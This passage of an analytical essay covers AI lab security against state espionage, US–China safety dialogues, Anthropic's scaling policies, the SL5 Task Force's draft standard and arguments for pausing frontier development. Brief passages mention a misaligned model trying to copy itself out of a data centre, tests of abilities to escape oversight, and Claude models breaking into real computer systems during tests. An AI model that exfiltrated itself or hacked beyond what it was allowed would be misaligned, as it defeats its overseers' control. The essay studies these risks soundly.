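The second mechanism is easier to imagine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation can convey some algorithmic secrets, and people who know such secrets attend international safety events. Participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under a Chinese ministry. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in dialogues to have closer ties to their government, on average, than Americans have to theirs.

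RAND's January 2025 commentary describes how cooperation on safety could help China even if everyone obeys the rules. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability could also be used to train a model to hack better. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

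The commentary's historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because an accidental launch would have been a disaster for both. It refused to share it with Pakistan, partly because officials feared that having more control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. Safer AI might likewise encourage China's armed forces to rely on it more. RAND also notes that earlier contact between experts helped make the Soviet cooperation possible. Americans might also learn from talks, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

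*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines whether joint work in each of four areas would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Judgement |
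|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a rival could build in a hidden way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | Common safety frameworks or a shared definition of an AI incident | States could bend the standards to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared cluster of computers for safety research | A rival could use it to improve its own AI or could tamper with it | Harder |
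| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Tests could expose sensitive information and ways of getting more out of a model | Harder |

The ranking rests on reasoning about each area, not on a count of past leaks, and each area contains safer and riskier projects. Without revealing much to each other, two countries could test whether models spread false information, but a joint test of how well AI can attack power stations might require each to describe the weaknesses of its own. The paper doesn't tell governments to avoid the harder areas altogether.

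Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. RAND's commentary favours non-technical subjects, while the four-way comparison rates some technical work on verification as suitable. Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that might help an AI escape oversight. But testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their methods can be valuable in themselves. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, examined more than 40 American and Chinese documents and set aside subjects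 that seemed too sensitive.

Guest and colleagues thought dialogues would add little to the spread of AI know-how. A researcher who wants to share a discovery can already publish it or present it at a conference, while one who thinks sharing it would be harmful will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. This argument works well for deliberate sharing, but it is less convincing for a tired researcher who says too much over dinner, or one who answers a series of harmless-sounding questions from someone trained to ask them.

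The same guide recommends meals and excursions because they help participants build trust, but an intelligence officer looking for recruits would welcome them too. Guest and Williams explicitly left out whether attending a dialogue makes someone more vulnerable to espionage, and said they would be pleased to see others analyse it. This omission is the weakest point in the organisers' published work. Their rules about agendas do not protect a participant's laptop in a hotel room or stop the personal approaches that most worried RAND's experts.

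No publicly documented theft of AI secrets, including Linwei Ding's, happened through a safety dialogue. This is good evidence that dialogues haven't been a major route for the kind of theft that companies detect, such as copying thousands of files. It is much weaker evidence that secrets haven't leaked in conversation, because speech leaves no trace in a computer log and the person who let a secret slip may never realise it.

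Chinese researchers have far more contact with American ones through other exchanges than through the safety dialogues. Researchers in the two countries publish together more than those of any other pair, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Knowledge has also flowed from China to the United States. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research centre in China introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper AI models, and American labs have built on it ever since. A government that wanted to stop know-how from passing between the two countries would have to restrict joint papers, conferences and hiring, and ending the safety dialogues would have little effect on these.

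## How labs and safety organisations answered

Labs have responded to the charge by promising security in published policies, and some safety researchers are helping to design defences against states. Other people accept that the labs can't stop China and conclude that they shouldn't be racing it. Some critics reject the idea of a national race altogether.

### Promises in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which a lab promises specific safeguards and security for models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

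Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. Including training mattered because spies can steal a model before its release.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. They combine filters that block dangerous answers with controls against theft of the weights. The protections don't cover state campaigns aimed at Anthropic, or theft by employees with access to the weights. Anthropic had added the exclusion for employees eight days earlier, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The summaries of this version and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) open with an identical promise, so a reader who compared only the summaries would have missed the change. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the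 older standard, but its declaration that it met the new one is less reassuring because it had just narrowed the standard.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic began separating what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research.

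| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of these kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
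| Automate or greatly speed up research in key fields, including AI | Ambitious security research; full records of important AI development work | Security roughly at SL4, strong enough to stop the leading states |

Anthropic recommends SL4, a level of defence against routine Chinese espionage, but doesn't promise to provide it. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own, though it made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

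Anthropic's policy would set the required level of security by the strongest plausible attacker that isn't bound by a credible safety regime, and parties to such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China joined one, Anthropic would recommend less protection against China. No such regime exists, so this condition doesn't excuse weak defences now. It does bear on the claim that engagement with China weakens security, because a lab could relax its security under a future agreement that was easier to sign than to enforce.

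Anthropic's plan for the most dangerous models relies on "moonshot R&D for security", research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched these projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. Launching them is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and the company describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

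Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy gives up too much, and he disputes the view of Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky that it preserves the old policy's aims. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe but also decides what counts as a good argument. He concludes that the policy has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Outside reviewers could provide some check on Anthropic's judgment if they have enough access and Anthropic publishes their findings.

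Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, compared the other two labs' frameworks in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo wrote that DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

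OpenAI reportedly tightened its controls that summer, after DeepSeek released R1, though by Nevo's account its framework didn't require it to. The frameworks are therefore better evidence of what the companies were willing to be held to than of what they actually did. The companies did not promise to stop a state in any of these versions.

### Designing defences against states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, achievable. It wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. Its members hope to finish the slow work before a lab makes that decision, because building a fortified data centre or redesigning a chip takes more than six months.

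Lisa Thiergart leads the task force. She previously spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, where she founded a team to study how to verify international AI agreements, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*. Her career is a counterexample to the idea that people interested in international cooperation ignore espionage. The group had about 40 people in May 2025 and a technical team of 100 by March 2026. The participants it thanks include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 80,000 Hours career review and now works at Anthropic.

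The group's main product so far is a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls that American government agencies already use. Labs would have to:

- cut the network used for developing models off from all outside networks
- keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, that run only tested and approved code and physically limit how fast data can leave
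- build to the standards of government rooms for secret intelligence, with shielding to stop equipment from leaking signals
- use AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them
- vet staff at five levels, and let only the most thoroughly vetted enter sensitive areas unescorted, in pairs
- screen all incoming data for hidden attacks.

Several of these requirements can't be met today. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their security features will stop a physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also write that reliably detecting malicious training data is an unsolved research problem. They aren't sure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's legal powers.

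The bandwidth limit could especially hamper research. Labs may want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Under the draft, any data above the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media, such as disks. The draft suggests that some training might still work if the sites synchronised once a day, which would allow about a hundred exchanges in a hundred-day run. It acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

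In a talk called *Security* (2025), Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. She thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, that labs could not replace all their foreign technical staff, and that top engineers would refuse to move to a remote desert data centre. She also left open whether a lab could keep running a model for users at SL5. If it couldn't, it would have to choose between protecting its best model and selling it.

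The financial cost is less certain because nobody has built such a facility at full scale. Nevo estimates that SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions" in funding. At $20 billion, they would cost 20 times the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for a top-priority state operation, although they would last for years and protect against many operations. He recommends starting with small prototypes that can run finished models but not train new ones.

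A limited version may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models with only proven technology, including links that let data travel in only one direction. Because it has fixed software and few connections, it suits an emergency service or a national security agency better than a lab that changes its models every week. It would protect a finished model, but researchers would still need somewhere else to develop the next one.

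In April 2026, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. If each engineer spent three months on this, their work would total about 38 person-years. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to the model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it still could not promise to stop an attack by a state.

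Defences against state-level attackers can also help contain runaway AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of a data centre as another kind of insider, and they expect many of the same barriers to hinder it. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for that danger. Thiergart doesn't believe any data centre could contain a superintelligence forever, but she thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

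Thiergart has also conceded part of the charge, telling her audience in 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late". That fits the record of early warnings followed by little hiring, and it comes from someone with no wish to discredit the safety community. The task force's draft is not yet a working defence, so labs will still depend on their existing controls against spies in 2026.

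### The case for not racing

If these defences are years away, one could conclude that the labs should stop building more powerful models until the defences are ready. Harjas (2026) argued for this in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, posted on LessWrong on December 6, two days after the story about the labs' security ratings.

Harjas's post starts from the labs' own argument for moving fast, that America must stay ahead of China. It then follows Aschenbrenner's argument that the theft of an automated AI researcher would erase this lead and the time it gives for safety work. Aschenbrenner wanted America to secure the labs and keep going, but Harjas concludes that America shouldn't let the labs build more advanced AI until they can withstand state hackers.

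Harjas cites Hacktron's entry into OpenAI's code as evidence and writes that start-ups have broken into labs "in a matter of hours". Hacktron's researchers took nearly three days and did not reach any model weights, so their entry is weak evidence of how easily a state could copy a model.

The argument also depends on what China would do during a pause. Chinese companies would slow down too, leaving America with most of its lead, if they advance mainly by copying American models, but they would catch up if they advance mainly through their own work. For a seven-month American lead to last through a two-year pause, about 70 percent of China's progress would have to come from American models. Two years is roughly the lower end of the time Nevo proposes for a national security effort. The calculation favours Harjas by assuming that this share of China's progress would stop at once, when Chinese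 companies could go on learning from models already released.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise, that less careful developers would take the lead, is also an objection to a pause by one company. It is a weaker objection to Harjas's proposal, which would apply to all the American labs. If China steals a careful developer's model, that developer has also failed to keep powerful AI in careful hands.

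In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024), his response to Aschenbrenner, Mowshowitz also opposes pushing towards superintelligence faster, and says that fixing security is one of the things that would have to happen before he changed his mind. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has more recently called for a pause until both alignment and security are "in a much better place", as Mowshowitz put it in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). These writers worry about AI escaping control and see the danger of theft as a further reason for caution.

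Anthropic took a step in this direction on November 30, 2026, when it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). One purpose was to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

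Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. The difference matters because spies could steal a finished model from Anthropic's servers before its release, but not a model that hasn't been trained.

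Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so even this modest step would shrink that lead if China keeps moving. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI safety, thinks such worries are exaggerated. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures have so little overall effect on the race that it isn't clear which country they help. A two-year halt would go much further than what most safety advocates have proposed.

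### Objections to the national-security story

Other critics think talk of a race is itself dangerous. A 2024 Effective Altruism Forum essay against Aschenbrenner draws on securitisation theory, which studies how a problem comes to justify emergency measures. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable. If the right audience agrees, governments can do things that normal politics would not allow. The size of the danger doesn't determine whether this happens. A country might tolerate a neighbour's power station whose pollution kills ten of its people a year, but bomb a missile site after an attack that killed five.

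The essay relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change as threats to all humanity. Sears found that these attempts tended to fail when great powers saw the issue as a contest for national survival. According to the essay, Aschenbrenner encourages such a contest. He mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

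A government that believes its survival depends on winning may race even when nobody is close behind. During the Cold War, Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. The essay applies this reasoning to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work. To get the lead, officials would have to convince everyone that national survival depends on winning, then persuade the same people to slow down. It also warns that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a rival might attack before America finished building it.

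Sears's cases give only moderate support to this argument. Countries cooperated fairly easily on the ozone hole, partly because the chemicals that caused it had little military value, whereas nuclear weapons had enormous military value from the start. A technology's military value could produce both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would not help much. One reader of the essay objected more simply that if Aschenbrenner's claims about AI and China are true, there is nothing wrong with saying so.

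The essay accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights may be useful, provided that governments pursue them through ordinary politics. It objects far more to a secret government project than to two-person approval or a limit on outgoing data.

The worry about secrecy grows as security measures get harsher. The essay recalls that once the American security establishment took control of atomic research, it sidelined scientists who wanted international controls. A sealed AI project could sideline safety researchers too, as the government and OpenBrain do in *AI 2027*, and make it harder for outsiders to learn about a dangerous model. The task force's draft would let a company's own chief security officer decide whether its facilities met the standard, which would add secrecy without any independent check.

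Good security can also limit the power of people inside a lab. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using the models to cause catastrophic harm. It also plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Such controls make it harder for one powerful person to misuse a model in secret, but an outside body would still have to see the records to know whether the controls worked.

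Those who want stronger security reply that theft would also start a race. A stolen model would immediately bring China level with America, giving both governments more reason to hurry. Thiergart adds that two countries at about the same level in AI would be strongly tempted to sabotage each other's systems, because the victim might never catch up. She therefore thinks the labs would need protection even if China already had equally good models. One can defend the labs on these grounds without describing the contest as a fight for national survival.

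### What governments ask of the labs

Aschenbrenner, Rosen and Neuberger all want the government involved. Nevo argues that its involvement is needed because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and so spends less on security than the country needs. He wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with the methods of a real foreign intelligence service. The government would own the full-scale SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

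Other proposals would reward companies for improving security. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for labs that reach a certain security level. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible measures, and a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage came first in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, a conflict the paper discloses. The deterrence recommendation doesn't obviously benefit the company, but deterrence works only if the government can detect a theft and identify the thief.

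Some proposals go much further. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Such a project could make the government directly responsible for security, but it could also give the government the control that worries Aschenbrenner's critics.

American policy in late 2026 was far from this. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold supported, calls for an NSA playbook on how labs can protect themselves, but the playbook would not by itself require them to do so.

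The federal government was still writing its standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has released a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, highlights the draft's warning that attackers could intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together, a problem the SL5 Task Force hasn't solved. NIST (2026) scheduled presentations of the task force's draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres for a workshop in July. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that a proper standard would let governments require a certain level of security when they buy AI services or approve exports.

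The White House has concentrated on what models can do. Cain (2026) reported in *China has subverted the AI race*, a column for The Spectator, that in August 2026 it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to review a voluntary, largely classified framework. The framework would give the government 30 days to test a model's hacking ability before release. In September, Trump announced a new agency called AI Force in response to industry leaders' calls to slow down, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Neither account describes a rule requiring labs to secure their weights against a state.

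California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft, but the company chooses how strong that protection is. A lab can therefore comply while stating openly, as Anthropic does, that it can't stop the most capable states from stealing its weights.
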